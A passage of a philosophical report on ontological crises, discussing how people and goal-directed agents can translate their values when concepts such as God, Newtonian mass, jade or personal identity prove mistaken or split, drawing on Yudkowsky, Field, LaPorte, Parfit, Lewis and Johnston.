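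One way to limit the loss is to undo only the beliefs that depended on the error. Yudkowsky contrasts the divine command theorist with Alice, who believes in private property. She is troubled to learn that property consists of atoms, and that even her body constantly exchanges atoms with an atmosphere that belongs to everybody. But her theory came from her sense that effort deserves a reward and from true facts about the economies of East and West Germany, and she never believed that objects carried tiny labels naming their true owners. She can therefore restate her theory in terms of atoms without starting over.

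The belief in universal rights is harder to classify. It partly grew out of a theological claim, but people have since found other reasons to hold it. Yudkowsky leaves open how much of a person's explicit morality a rescue should keep. With a future superintelligence in mind, he discusses a proposal to let somebody look at where each policy would lead and reject any result that horrifies them. He also gives the counterargument that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which glorious death in battle mattered so little.

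### When there is no earlier attitude

Some agents can't rewind because their goal has no earlier basis to return to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who obey a Hive Queen and feel, without ever having reasoned about it, that she knows everything. Then they begin to suspect that she doesn't. Since no theory led them to obey her, they can't abandon a theory and return to a more basic feeling. Arbital describes two possible rescues. The aliens could obey any Queen who knows a great deal, or they could try to build a superintelligent Queen who knows as much as possible.

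The aliens are better off than the former believer because their Queen exists, though she isn't all-knowing as they had thought. If they accept her limits, they stay loyal to the same individual but will sometimes obey mistaken orders. Building a better Queen would bring them closer to the role they had in mind, but they would be transferring their loyalty to a different individual. They have this second option only because an agent can sometimes make the thing it had wrongly assumed to exist. Yudkowsky thinks the aliens would be more likely to ask the Queen what to do. That would fit their loyalty to her, but she may not know how limited her knowledge is.

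He thinks people are in a similar position with moral responsibility. Their sense that others deserve blame seems to involve a kind of free will that nobody can coherently define, and they didn't get that sense from a theory. He suggests looking for a good rescue in such cases by imagining that we had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told us to despair about it. A child who had always known that heat was moving particles would simply like warm rooms. Aliens who had always known the Queen's limits might trust her about the hive and check what she said about astronomy.

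This test is less helpful when the false belief shaped a whole life. Someone who lost their faith at forty may have quite different goals from a person who grew up without religion, and may see no reason to adopt that person's goals.

Like the aliens, a machine may have no attitude that came before its instructions. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* uses the term "warrantless goals" for goals built on categories that have no causal connection to success. One example is the search for a sister who never existed. Another is a machine whose medieval builder thinks witches cause disease. The machine tries to kill as many witches as it can and measures its success by the amount of disease in the world. Eventually it finds that killing them makes no difference. When a new theory improves on an old one, some law usually connects their categories, as one connects atoms with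 their parts. But according to the thesis, it is hard to imagine what could justify a switch from witches to bacteria and viruses.

Lewis's method of definition suggests that the answer depends on how the role is defined. If a witch is whatever causes disease, then bacteria and viruses come close to filling the role, and the machine should fight them, for example by making soap. But if a witch is a person with magical powers, nothing fills the role. A goal anchored to samples would be far worse, because the samples would be real people whom courts had condemned as witches, and the machine might go on killing others like them.

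The machine can resolve this problem because its measure of success reflects what its builder wanted, which was less disease. It has no earlier attitude of its own, but it can rewind to the builder's. The thesis also describes a machine that can't do this. Its builder wants it to improve people's health but believes in the power of prayer, so the builder has it judge its work by how effectively it says prayers. This machine could learn a great deal of medicine and still have no reason to stop praying.

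Whether someone else could take the sister's place also depends on the purpose of the search. A cousin might do if the person who ordered the search was lonely, but not if they wanted to divide an inheritance among siblings. In a comment on Arbital, a reader asks whether you should bring lemonade to someone who wants orange juice when there is none in the refrigerator. Lemonade is a good substitute if they are thirsty, but not if they need the juice for a recipe.

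### The missing cake

Some people doubt that a missing referent threatens anyone's values. In an online debate about what happens to values when an ontology changes, one participant compared God to a cake. A boy walks home from school looking forward to the cake his mother promised to bake, but finds that she was too busy to make it. He still values cake as much as he did that morning, and he may decide to bake one himself. The participant argued that believers who lose their faith similarly learn that the world contains less of what they value, but their values stay the same.

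Another participant replied that the boy's cake would be worth having whether or not it exists, whereas believers think God's existence makes other things good. Losing God would therefore be more like losing the standard for what is good than missing out on one good thing.

Whether the comparison works depends on the kind of goal the believer had. The boy's utility function might give 1 to an afternoon with cake and 0 to an afternoon without it, so it still applies when he finds no cake in the kitchen, and he has only had bad news. A believer who longs to meet God has a goal of the same form. But a divine command theorist scores each state by how much God approves of it, and this rule gives no score to a state without God. The theorist therefore faces an ontological crisis, because even giving every such state a score of 0 would be a decision about how to extend the rule.

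In a related debate, philosophers disagree about whether God's existence would make the world better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* describes one position on which nobody can compare a world with God to a world without God. If that is right, a former believer can't even say that things are worse than they had seemed. Another argument concerns people in the opposite position, who have built their lives so closely around God's absence that God's existence would make those lives meaningless.

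The participant who introduced the cake argued that a divine command theorist who values things only because God commands them values those things as a means, so losing them leaves the theorist's final values intact. A critic responded with the example of a robot that values only pleasure and learns that consciousness is impossible in its universe. The cake's defender accepted that such a universe would be worthless to the robot and saw no problem with that. This position is consistent, but it means that an agent's values can survive a discovery unchanged and still leave the agent with no reason to do anything.

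The critic also argued that a person who loses their faith becomes a different agent in the same body, whom the earlier believer would have rejected as a successor. The defender suspected that religions encourage this thought to keep their followers, and noted that a person who has left may later deny it.

Few believers are as single-minded as the robot or the divine command theorist. Most also love their families and enjoy ordinary pleasures, and they break commandments often enough to suggest that pleasing God is only one of their goals. If they lose that goal, they can still use the others to rank their options. Someone who had put God's wishes absolutely first would have only the preferences they once used to break ties. They might have to decide how to live based on a taste for gardening that had previously affected only their free afternoons.

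## When the referent splits into several things

Some discoveries show that a word in a goal, which seemed to name one thing, covered two or more, and that people's past use of the word doesn't favour any one of them. This can happen with words for minerals, physical quantities and, in some thought experiments, persons. The best-known example is "mass", which Hartry Field discussed in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973).

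### Newton's word "mass"

In Newton's physics, an object has a single mass. It is the same for every observer, and multiplying it by the object's velocity gives its momentum. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, no single quantity has both properties. An object's proper mass m, also called its rest mass, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass is m/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed relative to the observer and c is the speed of light. Multiplying relativistic mass by velocity gives momentum. For a car on a motorway, the two masses differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion, so Newton could not have noticed the difference.

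Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, goes through Field's argument in detail, starting with two of Newton's beliefs. Newton thought that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass but not of proper mass. He also thought that mass is the same in every frame of reference (for every observer, however they are moving), which is true of proper mass but not of relativistic mass. Whichever quantity we take him to have meant, one of these beliefs is true and the other is false.

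The rest of what Newton said doesn't settle which quantity he meant. He would have been right on either reading if he had put an object on a balance and reported a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms, or if he had said that it takes more force to speed up a more massive body. Field concludes that there is no fact of the matter about which quantity Newton was referring to. But if "mass" had referred to nothing, Newton could not have said anything true about the object on the balance. Field proposes that the word partially referred to both quantities and fully referred to neither.

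Partial reference differs from ordinary ambiguity. "Bank" is ambiguous, but on any one occasion a speaker usually means either the side of a river or a place that keeps money. In a story of Kitcher's that Ryan retells, a millionairess called Eustacia Evergreen hires an impersonator to live among her neighbours. When a neighbour offers to introduce a friend to the famous Eustacia, Kitcher takes the neighbour to mean the millionairess. When the same neighbour says that Eustacia invited everyone to a party, the name refers to the impersonator. The neighbour's main intention determines the referent each time. Newton's intentions couldn't determine a single referent, because he always meant the one quantity that had both properties.

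Field also needs a rule for when sentences containing such a word are true. An admissible assignment matches the word to one of the things it partially refers to, and to the same one throughout the sentence. The sentence is true if it is true on every admissible assignment, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Newton's report of the weighing is therefore true, while "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "Mass is the same in every frame" are neither true nor false. Joining those two sentences with "and" produces a false sentence, because each assignment makes one half of it false. That seems right, since Newton's mistake was to think that one quantity had both properties.

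In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field describes an earlier split. Before Newton, people who said that one thing was heavier than another did not distinguish mass from weight. A 20-kilogram rock on the moon has more mass than a 10-kilogram rock on earth but weighs less, so there is no fact about which is heavier in the old sense. If both rocks are on earth, the 20-kilogram rock is heavier whether "heavier" refers to mass or weight.

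He also admits that the rule is hard to state without circularity. An assignment is admissible if it is correct or if there is no fact of the matter about whether it is correct, so the rule can't explain what it is for there to be no fact of the matter. This is a problem for a theory of truth, but an agent only needs a list of the candidates that its old goal doesn't decide between.

### An agent that wants mass

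Suppose an agent that believes Newton's physics adopts the goal of having as much mass as possible, and then learns about relativity. It can choose one of several lumps of metal, some at rest in its laboratory and others moving through the laboratory at 80% of the speed of light. At that speed, relativistic mass is five-thirds of proper mass.

| Lump | Proper mass (kg) | Relativistic mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
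| 10 kg at rest | 10 | 10 |
| 8 kg at 0.8 of light speed | 8 | 13.3 |
| 12 kg at rest | 12 | 12 |
| 6 kg at 0.8 of light speed | 6 | 10 |

If the agent is choosing between the last two lumps, it can take the 12-kilogram one without deciding what "mass" meant, since that lump has more mass on both readings. Between the first two, the choice depends on the reading, because the lump at rest has more proper mass and the moving one has more relativistic mass.

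The agent could leave that pair unranked. It would prefer one lump to another only if the first had more mass on every admissible assignment, which is Field's rule applied to the sentence "This lump has more mass than that one". This approach is faithful to the old goal but risky for an agent that treats unranked options as interchangeable. Suppose it has the 10-kilogram lump at rest and swaps it for the moving 8-kilogram lump, since it prefers neither. It then swaps the moving lump for a 9-kilogram lump at rest, again having no preference. It has now lost a kilogram on both readings. To avoid this, it has to remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse than that.

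Alternatively, the agent could give each reading a weight and add up the results. If proper mass gets a weight of w and relativistic mass gets 1 − w, the moving 8-kilogram lump scores 13.3 − 5.3w. The lump at rest scores 10 whatever the weights are, so the agent should take the lump at rest if w is more than 0.625. This completes the ranking, but the agent still needs a value for w. If "mass" had referred to one of the two quantities all along, without anyone knowing which, w could be the probability that it was proper mass, and the agent could maximise expected utility as usual. Some philosophers do think that vague words have precise boundaries that nobody can discover. Field finds this "beyond belief". If he is right, the agent has nothing to be uncertain about, so w is a measure of how much the agent cares about each quantity, not a probability. The old goal doesn't contain that information.

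The agent could also choose one reading and drop the other. The astronomer Arthur Eddington noticed that Newton's law of gravity had become ambiguous in the same way, because it depends on the masses of the two bodies. In a passage that appears in *Attractive Heaviside-Maxwellian (Vector) Gravity from Special Relativity and Quantum Field Theory* (2017), he imagined a learned judge interpreting Newton's statement like a will, and remarked that this was hardly the way to settle a scientific question. It is a much better way to settle a question about a goal, because experiments can test a theory of gravity but can't show which mass the agent ought to want. A judge would ask what the person who set the goal wanted mass for. Someone who wanted it to make projectiles hard to push off course would be happy with the fast 8-kilogram lump, which resists a sideways push as much as a slow lump of 13.3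 kilograms. Someone who wanted metal to melt down for tools would prefer the 10 kilograms at rest.

Relativistic mass also has a drawback as a goal, whatever Newton meant, because it depends on the observer. For an observer travelling with the fast lump, that lump has a relativistic mass of 8 kilograms and the one in the laboratory has 16.7, so the ranking is reversed. If the agent cared about relativistic mass as measured in its own frame, it could accelerate itself to 0.8 of light speed and raise the mass of everything it left behind by two-thirds. To avoid this, it would need to pick a fixed frame, and Newton's physics would give it no basis for choosing one.

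According to *Newton's Second Law and the Concept of Relativistic Mass* (2018), classical mass had three features: it was the same for every observer, it was additive, and it measured inertia. Proper mass keeps only the first. It isn't additive because a system's proper mass includes the energy of its parts' motion. If two 8-kilogram lumps fly in opposite directions, each at 0.8 of light speed, their proper masses add up to 16 kilograms, but the pair as a whole has a proper mass of 26.7 kilograms. An agent choosing between this pair and a single 20-kilogram lump at rest would have to decide whether to count the mass of the parts or of the whole.

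Duerr and Pitts (2026), in *From Mass to Energy-Momentum*, would count the whole. They argue that mass is no longer a fundamental quantity in relativistic field theory, and that its successor is rest-energy, the energy a system has in the frame where its total momentum is zero. Rest-energy divided by c² plays several of mass's old roles. For example, heating a box of thin gas makes the box harder to accelerate, just as adding matter would. But Duerr and Pitts acknowledge that rest-energy keeps only some of those roles. An agent that adopted their successor could pursue its goal by heating things, which someone who told it to collect mass in 1700 would not have expected.

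Ryan reports an objection from Papineau that these further splits seem to strengthen. Field thinks that many current scientific terms are themselves indeterminate. Papineau asks why, if "proper mass" and "relativistic mass" will also split, we should suppose that any of Newton's statements is simply true. The same worry applies to the agent's confidence that 12 kilograms at rest is better than 6 kilograms in motion. But a term can split without unsettling every sentence that contains it. For example, a reading of "between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms" can be true of two candidates that differ by a billionth of a gram. The objection does give the agent a reason to trust comparisons with wide margins more than those with narrow ones, since later candidates are less likely to overturn them.

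### Whether Newton meant proper mass all along

The agent would face no indeterminacy if "mass" had always referred to one of the two quantities. John Earman and Arthur Fine argued in *Against indeterminacy* (1977) that there was strong evidence that Newton's term denoted proper mass. They accepted that partial reference was possible in principle, but denied that "mass" was an example of it. They also denied that the word is ambiguous in modern physics.

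Rivadulla takes their side in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change* (2004). On his account, an object has only one mass, the proper mass, and Newton's mistake was about momentum, for which the correct formula is γmv, where γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Physicists who attached γ to the mass invented a second quantity that they didn't need. Rivadulla quotes a 1948 letter in which Einstein advised against using any mass other than rest mass for a moving body, because he thought the other quantity had no clear definition.

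Newton's formula for momentum can even hold for proper mass. A clock that travels with an object at 0.8 times the speed of light runs at 0.6 times the normal rate, so if we use that clock to time the object's journey across the laboratory, we get five-thirds of the velocity that a laboratory clock would give. Proper mass times this velocity equals the momentum. If we measure velocity this way, both of the beliefs that Field set against each other are true of proper mass.

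This is a good reply, though it moves some of the indeterminacy from "mass" to "velocity". Newton didn't distinguish between the two clocks, because he thought all good clocks would agree. In his later paper, Field allows the candidates for different words to be linked, so that choosing one for "mass" also chooses one for "velocity". One admissible assignment could pair relativistic mass with ordinary velocity, and another could pair proper mass with velocity by the travelling clock. The second pairing keeps both beliefs about mass true but causes other problems. For example, it gives light no velocity, because a clock can't travel with light. Whether proper mass is the better candidate overall depends on how much each of Newton's beliefs counts.

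Norton suggests a shorter argument for a single referent. Newtonian and relativistic physics give the moon almost exactly the same mass, so he thinks "mass" must refer to the same property of the moon in both. But this close match doesn't single out one property, because the moon's proper mass and its relativistic mass are both extremely close to the Newtonian figure.

Modern usage doesn't settle what Newton meant either. Most particle physicists now use "mass" for proper mass, but Petkov objects in *On Relativistic Mass* to what he regards as a campaign against the concept of relativistic mass. Even if the campaign succeeded completely, it would show only what physicists had decided to call mass. Newton's word might have been indeterminate until they decided.

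### Jade

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argued in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that scientists and other speakers often make such decisions and then describe them as discoveries. One of his examples is jade. Chinese craftsmen had carved a stone called nephrite for thousands of years before traders began importing large amounts of another stone, now called jadeite, from Burma in the eighteenth century. The two look alike and are both very tough. Both now count as jade, even though nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium and jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium.

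On Putnam's account of samples, we might expect that the Burmese stone was not jade, just as XYZ on Twin Earth is not water, because the old samples were nephrite and the new stone had a different composition. LaPorte thinks that speakers could have rejected the new stone as jade without making a mistake, and that they made none in accepting it. Their earlier use of the word had not settled whether the new stone counted as jade, and they decided that later.

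Suppose a collector of the time wanted as many jade carvings as possible, and could buy either two made of nephrite or three made of jadeite. If "jade" meant only nephrite, the first purchase would add two jade carvings and the second none. If it meant either stone, they would add two and three. Knowing everything about both stones would not settle which purchase better satisfies the old goal. If LaPorte is right, more research into jade won't help, and the collector has to decide.

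The collector doesn't have to follow everyone else's decision. If other people accept jadeite as jade, the stones that shops label "jade" will change. The collector's goal may change too, if the aim was to impress guests who admire whatever people call jade. But a collector who loved the stone that ancient craftsmen carved could keep buying nephrite and use a more exact word for it.

The choice becomes harder if the collector's original samples were mixed. Ryan describes Devitt's extension of partial reference, in which a word partially refers to two kinds of thing if its causal history leads back to both. A goal anchored to a drawer of green stones, half of them nephrite and half jadeite, would then partially concern each kind. Going back to the samples would show that there are two kinds but would not narrow the goal to one of them.

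### The heat of chillies and fires

Unlike proper and relativistic mass, the two kinds of jade are separate things, so a collector can want both. The same is true of warmth in a variation that Arbital gives on its example of people who value warmth for its own sake. Suppose these people had always treated the heat of a chilli and the heat of a fire as the same valuable thing. They then learn that only the fire's heat consists of moving particles. (A chilli feels hot because one of its chemicals sets off nerve endings that also respond to high temperatures.)

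Under Arbital's default rule for rescues, there would be two kinds of valuable warmth, and people could go on enjoying both. But the discovery might also change how they feel, and they might decide that only fires are really warm. Arbital leaves open which outcome is better.

Keeping both kinds still requires a decision about how much each is worth. Someone who can afford either a sack of chillies or a load of firewood needs to know more than that both are warm. The old goal may happen to settle this, for instance if people had always compared warm things by how hot they felt. But someone who cared about warmth outside their own body would find that answer hard to accept, because a very hot chilli can feel hotter than a fire without heating anything.

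### Goals that depend on what came first

The philosopher Mark Wilson invented a case in which chance decides how people extend a word. *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness* retells the first half. A tribe of Druids has lived for centuries on a remote island, speaking an old form of English. One day a bomber appears, and they all cry out that a great silver bird is falling. "Bird" seems to them exactly the right word, and they go on using it for aircraft.

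In the other version of Wilson's story, nobody sees the bomber arrive. The islanders later find it in the forest, with its crew living around it, and call it a great silver house. When they eventually see an aircraft fly, they don't call it a bird. In both versions, they believe they are using their words as they always have. Before the bomber arrived, nothing in their use of "bird" had settled whether the word applied to aircraft.

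Now suppose the island has a warden whose goal is to have as many birds there as possible, and a visitor offers to build an airfield on the nesting grounds. If the islanders first saw the bomber in the air, the warden may count every aircraft as a bird and accept the offer. If they first found it on the ground, the warden will refuse. By then the warden may know the same facts in both versions, including that aircraft fly, carry people and don't lay eggs. The two wardens have different goals only because they learned these facts in a different order.

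An agent that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule ends up with the same ones whether it learns A and then B or B and then A. But the order of discoveries can affect how an agent translates its goal, because each translation changes the concept it applies to the next discovery. Once "bird" includes bombers, it is easy to add helicopters. In the warmth example, people who first learned that a fire's heat is moving particles might later dismiss the chilli's warmth as an illusion. If they had learned how the nerves work first, they might have decided that warmth was whatever sets off those nerves, and counted both the fire and the chilli as warm.

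Something similar happened with mass. Rivadulla, following the physicist Lev Okun, traces the idea that mass increases with speed to Hendrik Lorentz in 1899. The four-dimensional geometry that makes proper mass look like the natural choice came almost a decade later. By then many physicists were used to a mass that varied, and influential books kept teaching it long afterwards. An agent that took its translation of "mass" from a 1930s textbook could easily have ended up maximising relativistic mass, while an agent with the same original goal and a textbook from the 2000s would probably have chosen proper mass.

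A record of the original goal helps here too, because the agent can translate it again using everything it has learned. The warden could ask what the islanders would have said if they had seen the bomber in the air and on the ground on the same day. They might have invented a new word, and then the warden would have had no reason to trade nests for a runway. The answer won't always be so clear, but if an agent finds that learning the same facts in a different order would have given it a different goal, it has good evidence that its old goal didn't settle the question. It should then be slow to sacrifice anything for a goal that depends on that order, especially if somebody else arranged it. For example, a pilot who wanted the islanders to protect the aircraft could have made sure they saw it fly first.

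## Revised concepts of persons

Most people could accept a fairly arbitrary decision about whether jadeite counts as jade, but would find it much harder to accept one about whether they will be alive next week. Nearly everyone has goals about particular people, including themselves, and those goals depend on a concept of what makes someone the same person over time. Philosophers disagree about what that concept refers to, and some think people care about its referent more than they should.

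### What "the same person" does and what it might refer to

*Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Hummel, 2018) quotes an example from the philosopher John Perry. You learn that a truck will run someone over tomorrow, and you feel pity and think about how frail life is. Then you learn that you are that person, and your pity gives way to something much more urgent.

This special concern for one's own future is part of the conceptual role of "the same person". The concept also governs anticipation, responsibility and promises. People look forward to their own holidays in a way that they can't look forward to a stranger's, they blame the person who did the deed rather than someone who resembles them, and they take a promise to bind the person who made it. In everyday life, people judge whether someone is the same person by face, voice and memories, which almost always lead to the same judgment.

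Philosophers have proposed three main referents for "person". One is the soul, in which case someone remains the same person as long as they have the same soul. Animalists hold that a person is a living human organism and lasts as long as the organism does. Psychological continuity theorists hold that a person lasts as long as a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and other mental connections continues. Hummel considers animalism and psychological continuity the most popular theories today.

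An animalist would say that a patient in a permanent vegetative state still exists, whereas a psychological theorist would say that the patient no longer does. The two theories also disagree about what happens if surgeons move someone's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought and memory, into a human body that lacks one. The psychological theory implies that the person goes with the cerebrum, while the animalist theory implies that the person stays behind and has lost an organ. If this happened to a man whose daughter had promised to look after him, she would have to decide which of the two patients to care for.

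Some philosophers suspect that the psychological and biological theories are each right about part of the concept's role. They suggest that psychological continuity makes people responsible for their past, while people who hope to survive are hoping for biological continuity. "The same person" would then partly refer to each kind of continuity, as Newton's "mass" partly referred to each of two quantities.

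Indivisible souls could settle all such cases, if they existed. Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, suspects that many people who don't believe in souls still think as if they did. He imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace anywhere from none to all of a patient's cells with exact duplicates. If "Will that be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer, then at some point in the range, replacing a few more cells must end the patient's life. Nobody could find this point, because the person who woke up would always be exactly like the patient and claim to be the patient.

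Parfit thinks that souls might have existed but that we have no good evidence for them. Assuming there are none, he compares the patient to an audio system with half its components replaced. Someone who knows which components are new can still ask whether it is the same system, but has nothing left to find out about it. A person whose goal was the survival of their soul has lost the goal's referent, and can respond in the same three ways as someone who stops believing in God. People who never had a theory about souls may find they had been relying on something like one.

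### The man who divides

Parfit's best-known argument concerns a man who divides like an amoeba. He first published it in *Personal Identity* (1971), building on a case invented by David Wiggins. It assumes that the two halves of the man's brain are exactly alike and that either half could support a full mental life. The argument has eight steps:

1. The man would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into another body.
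2. People can survive the loss of half their brain, as some have after strokes and injuries.
3. So the man would survive if surgeons moved half of his brain into a new body and destroyed the other half.
4. If surgeons instead moved each half into a different body, the man would have the same relation to each of the two resulting people as he has to the one person in step 3.
5. He can't be identical with both of them, because they are two people, and nothing could make him one of them rather than the other.
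6. So neither of them can correctly be called the original man.
7. But his relation to each of them contains everything that mattered in step 3.
8. So what matters in survival is not identity.

One might resist step 5 by saying that the man survives as one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit doesn't find this absurd. He imagines being able to disconnect the halves of his brain during a maths exam, work on a different calculation with each, and then reunite them to write out the better answer, remaining one person throughout. But the two people who leave the operating theatre could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. If they fought a duel, we would have to say that three people were fighting, one on each side and one on both.

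For step 7, Parfit compares the man to someone who hears of a drug that would double their years of life and regards taking it as death. In the man's case, the extra years run at the same time. Parfit also imagines a community in which every child has a twin and being an only child causes psychological damage. If some children were born as triplets, their parents would be wrong to despair that the children had no twins, since each child needed only to have at least one sibling.

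Gustafsson (2017) argues that Parfit's argument fails against the view it was meant to attack, which is that surviving to a future time matters because it means being identical with someone alive then. Gustafsson also offers a repaired version of the argument. For example, the man might definitely be one of the two people even though there is no fact about which. He would then be identical with someone alive after the operation, and his survival could matter because of that identity. Parfit can reply that this doesn't explain why the man has every reason to care about both people when he could be identical with at most one.

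In this report's terms, Parfit keeps the role of "the same person" but gives up its old referent, partly by redefining the concepts that make up the role. A q-memory is an apparent memory that comes in the right way from someone's experience, whether or not it was one's own. An ordinary memory is a q-memory of one's own experience. Both people in the division case would q-remember the man's childhood. Before the operation, the man could q-intend to continue his career as one of them and to try something new as the other. Each definition keeps the function of the ordinary concept but drops the requirement that the person who remembers be the one who had the experience, or that the person who acts be the one who formed the intention.

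The two translations conflict if the man has a choice of operations. Suppose he will die without surgery. A transplant of one half of his brain has a 60% chance of working. A transplant of both halves has a 90% chance of producing two healthy people and a 10% chance of producing none. If he assigns 1 to futures that contain someone identical with him and 0 to the rest, the single transplant has an expected value of 0.6 and the double transplant has an expected value of 0. If he instead assigns 1 to futures in which at least one person continues his mental life, the expected values are 0.6 and 0.9.

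Some of the role is lost, however, because identity is all-or-nothing, whereas most of the relations that Parfit thinks matter have degrees. He imagines beings like us that reproduce by dividing. Each is as close to its immediate successors as a person is to themselves tomorrow, but a successor four divisions later may have none of its memories, plans or habits. A goal of survival that followed these connections would give the distant future less weight than the near future, even for someone who never divides. A twenty-year-old might then save less for a pension because the pensioner will have little in common with them.

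The relation Parfit recommends in place of personal identity gives less support to anticipation. He admitted that he would not look forward to the life of a replica that continued his own, and he suspected that people's special concern for their own futures has no basis. The relation therefore fills the role of identity only approximately. Whether it is close enough depends on whether someone mainly wants their plans carried out or mainly wants to be there to experience the future.

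### Two people in one chair

According to the seminar notes *Lewis* (2001), David Lewis accepted both that identity is what matters in survival and that psychological continuity and connectedness are. He regarded a person as a series of momentary stages that are mentally connected to one another. The lecture notes *Survival and Identity* apply this view to division. If one stage before the operation connects to two stages after it, then two persons were present from the beginning and shared their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork.

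On this view, the conflict between the two transplants disappears. The double transplant has a 90% chance of saving everybody in the patient's chair, because there are two persons there and each goes on living in one of the new bodies. The old referent also survives, although it was two persons rather than one. A drawback is that the number of persons in the chair depends on what the surgeons do next, so if they cancel the operation, there was only ever one.

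Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, argued that the reconciliation fails. Suppose one of the two persons dies soon after the operation and the other lives for many years. Before the operation they shared every thought, including a wish to survive. The stages they shared have a long mental future, so continuity has preserved what matters, yet one of the two persons is dead. Lewis answered that people who share every thought can't each wish for their own survival in particular. They could only wish that at least one of them would survive, or that both would, and the first, weaker wish came true. But this concedes a good deal to Parfit, since it allows a person to get what they wanted by having somebody else live on.

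### Organisms

Animalists would stop the argument earlier. If surgeons remove only the cerebrum, the organism stays behind, kept alive by its brain stem, so the man doesn't survive in a new body even in step 3. (Some animalists accept step 1, because they count a whole brain, which includes the brain stem, as a severely reduced animal.) *Another Argument for Animalism* gives one reason to accept animalism. If you are not an animal, then presumably your parents weren't animals either, nor were theirs, and so on through all your ancestors, which is hard to reconcile with evolution. An opponent could reply that your ancestors had animal bodies without being identical with them, much as Parfit thinks a statue isn't identical with the bronze it is made of.

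Parfit doesn't need to win that argument. He offers a different case for people who identify a person with a body. A partly paralysed man has a twin brother who is dying of a brain disease, and surgeons could graft the man's head onto the brother's healthy body. On their view, the man would die and his brother would wake up believing that he was the man. Parfit thinks the man should accept the operation anyway. His death would consist only of the replacement of his body below the neck, which nobody would mind if it didn't count as death.

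This seems right, but it shows that a theory of the referent may settle little about a goal. A person could be convinced that they are an organism and still care more about where their thoughts and memories go. Similarly, if the vegetative patient had only wanted to stay alive, and being alive means being a living organism, doctors could satisfy the goal by keeping the heart beating for years. Some people write living wills to prevent that. They presumably wanted to stay alive because of what living people can do and feel.

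### Whether concern needs a foundation

Parfit has another argument, which doesn't depend on surgery and compares a person to a copse. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, hearing that the hill has a copse teaches you only that such a group is called a "copse". Parfit thinks that facts about identity likewise consist in facts about bodies and minds. He argues that when one fact consists in others in this way, only those other facts can matter, because otherwise we would be treating language as more important than reality.

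Mark Johnston replied that if physicalism is true, this reasoning implies that nothing matters. Every fact would consist in facts about fundamental particles, and the movements of particles don't matter in themselves. Johnston concluded that a fact can matter more than the facts that make it up. A painting can be valuable even though its paint and canvas have little value of their own.

Parfit answered that he meant a closer relation than the one between particles and people. Someone who knew all about the trees and understood the word "copse" could work out whether there was a copse, but someone who knew how every particle in a body moved and understood the word "person" still couldn't work out everything important about the person. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* sets out Johnston's rejoinder that nobody can discover by reflecting on concepts that a person is nothing more than a body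 and a series of mental events. Parfit himself thought that evidence of reincarnation could have shown otherwise. The paper accepts this and recommends a Buddhist view instead, on which no composite thing is ultimately real and persons are useful fictions.

Parfit seems to have a better defence than the paper allows. He said that people could work out the facts about identity if they had no false beliefs about what persons are. Ruling out souls may take evidence, but the step from there to the facts about identity could still be conceptual.

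Johnston's positive view doesn't depend on winning this exchange. In *Reasons and reductionism* (1992), he grants that many everyday boundaries match our practical concerns and no deeper division in nature. If those concerns stand up to criticism, he thinks, the boundaries are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets". A mother who stops believing in souls has learned something about what her son is, but not that he is worth any less. She can still want him, and not merely someone like him, to be happy, so her goal keeps its role and its referent even though she has given up a theory about the referent.

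Johnston also claims that division has no implications for what people should value in the actual world. Garrett (2004), in *Johnston on Fission*, replies that Johnston's reasons don't establish this claim, even if it is true. Johnston's caution has some merit, because a person whose concern has always followed identity could extend it to both people after a division, as a sensible exception, without revising it anywhere else. But this works only while divisions remain rare or imaginary. Parfit describes beings that fuse every autumn and divide every spring, and for them division would be normal rather than exceptional.

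According to the *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, Johnston later came to think that a person's pattern of concern helps determine who they are, much as people's responses to a surface help determine that it is red. On this view, extremely good people, who care about others as much as themselves, would live on in the people who come after them. This makes the referent depend on part of the role. It also has the odd consequence that someone afraid of dying could change whether they survive by changing whom they identify with.

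### Wei Dai and Yudkowsky on continuity

*Beware Selective Nihilism* (Wei Dai, 2012) raises Johnston's worry about nihilism in a different setting. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and ethics on LessWrong, was responding to a post by Yudkowsky. Many people fear that a machine that scanned and destroyed their body, then built a copy elsewhere, would kill them because the copy would be made of different atoms. Yudkowsky had argued that quantum physics makes this fear senseless, because particles of the same kind have no individual identities and so there is no fact about whether the copy has "the same" ones.

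Wei Dai thinks that people naturally value both physical and psychological continuity. They hesitate to step into the machine because they value the former, and they refuse to let anyone gradually alter their brain until they have a completely different mind because they value the latter. On his reading, Yudkowsky told them to stop valuing physical continuity because it doesn't exist at the level of fundamental physics. But pain and happiness don't exist at that level either, so anyone who applied the argument consistently would have to stop caring about them too.

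Yudkowsky replied that he still valued continuity, but had tried to place it in causes or patterns after the idea of continuity in particles turned out to be nonsense. He recommends the same kind of rescue for warmth. Wei Dai answered that people may value several kinds of continuity at once, and that physical continuity may reduce to something other than the identity of particles. If so, moving all concern for continuity to patterns would discard one value while seeming to preserve it.

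Another commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, defended Yudkowsky by arguing that pain, even if it isn't fundamental, might reduce to physical processes that are, whereas talk of the same particle persisting has no meaning in quantum mechanics. So a person could consistently discard the idea of a persisting particle and keep that of pain. Wei Dai accepted that this would justify discarding physical continuity if nothing else could give it a meaning, but said that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that nothing else could.

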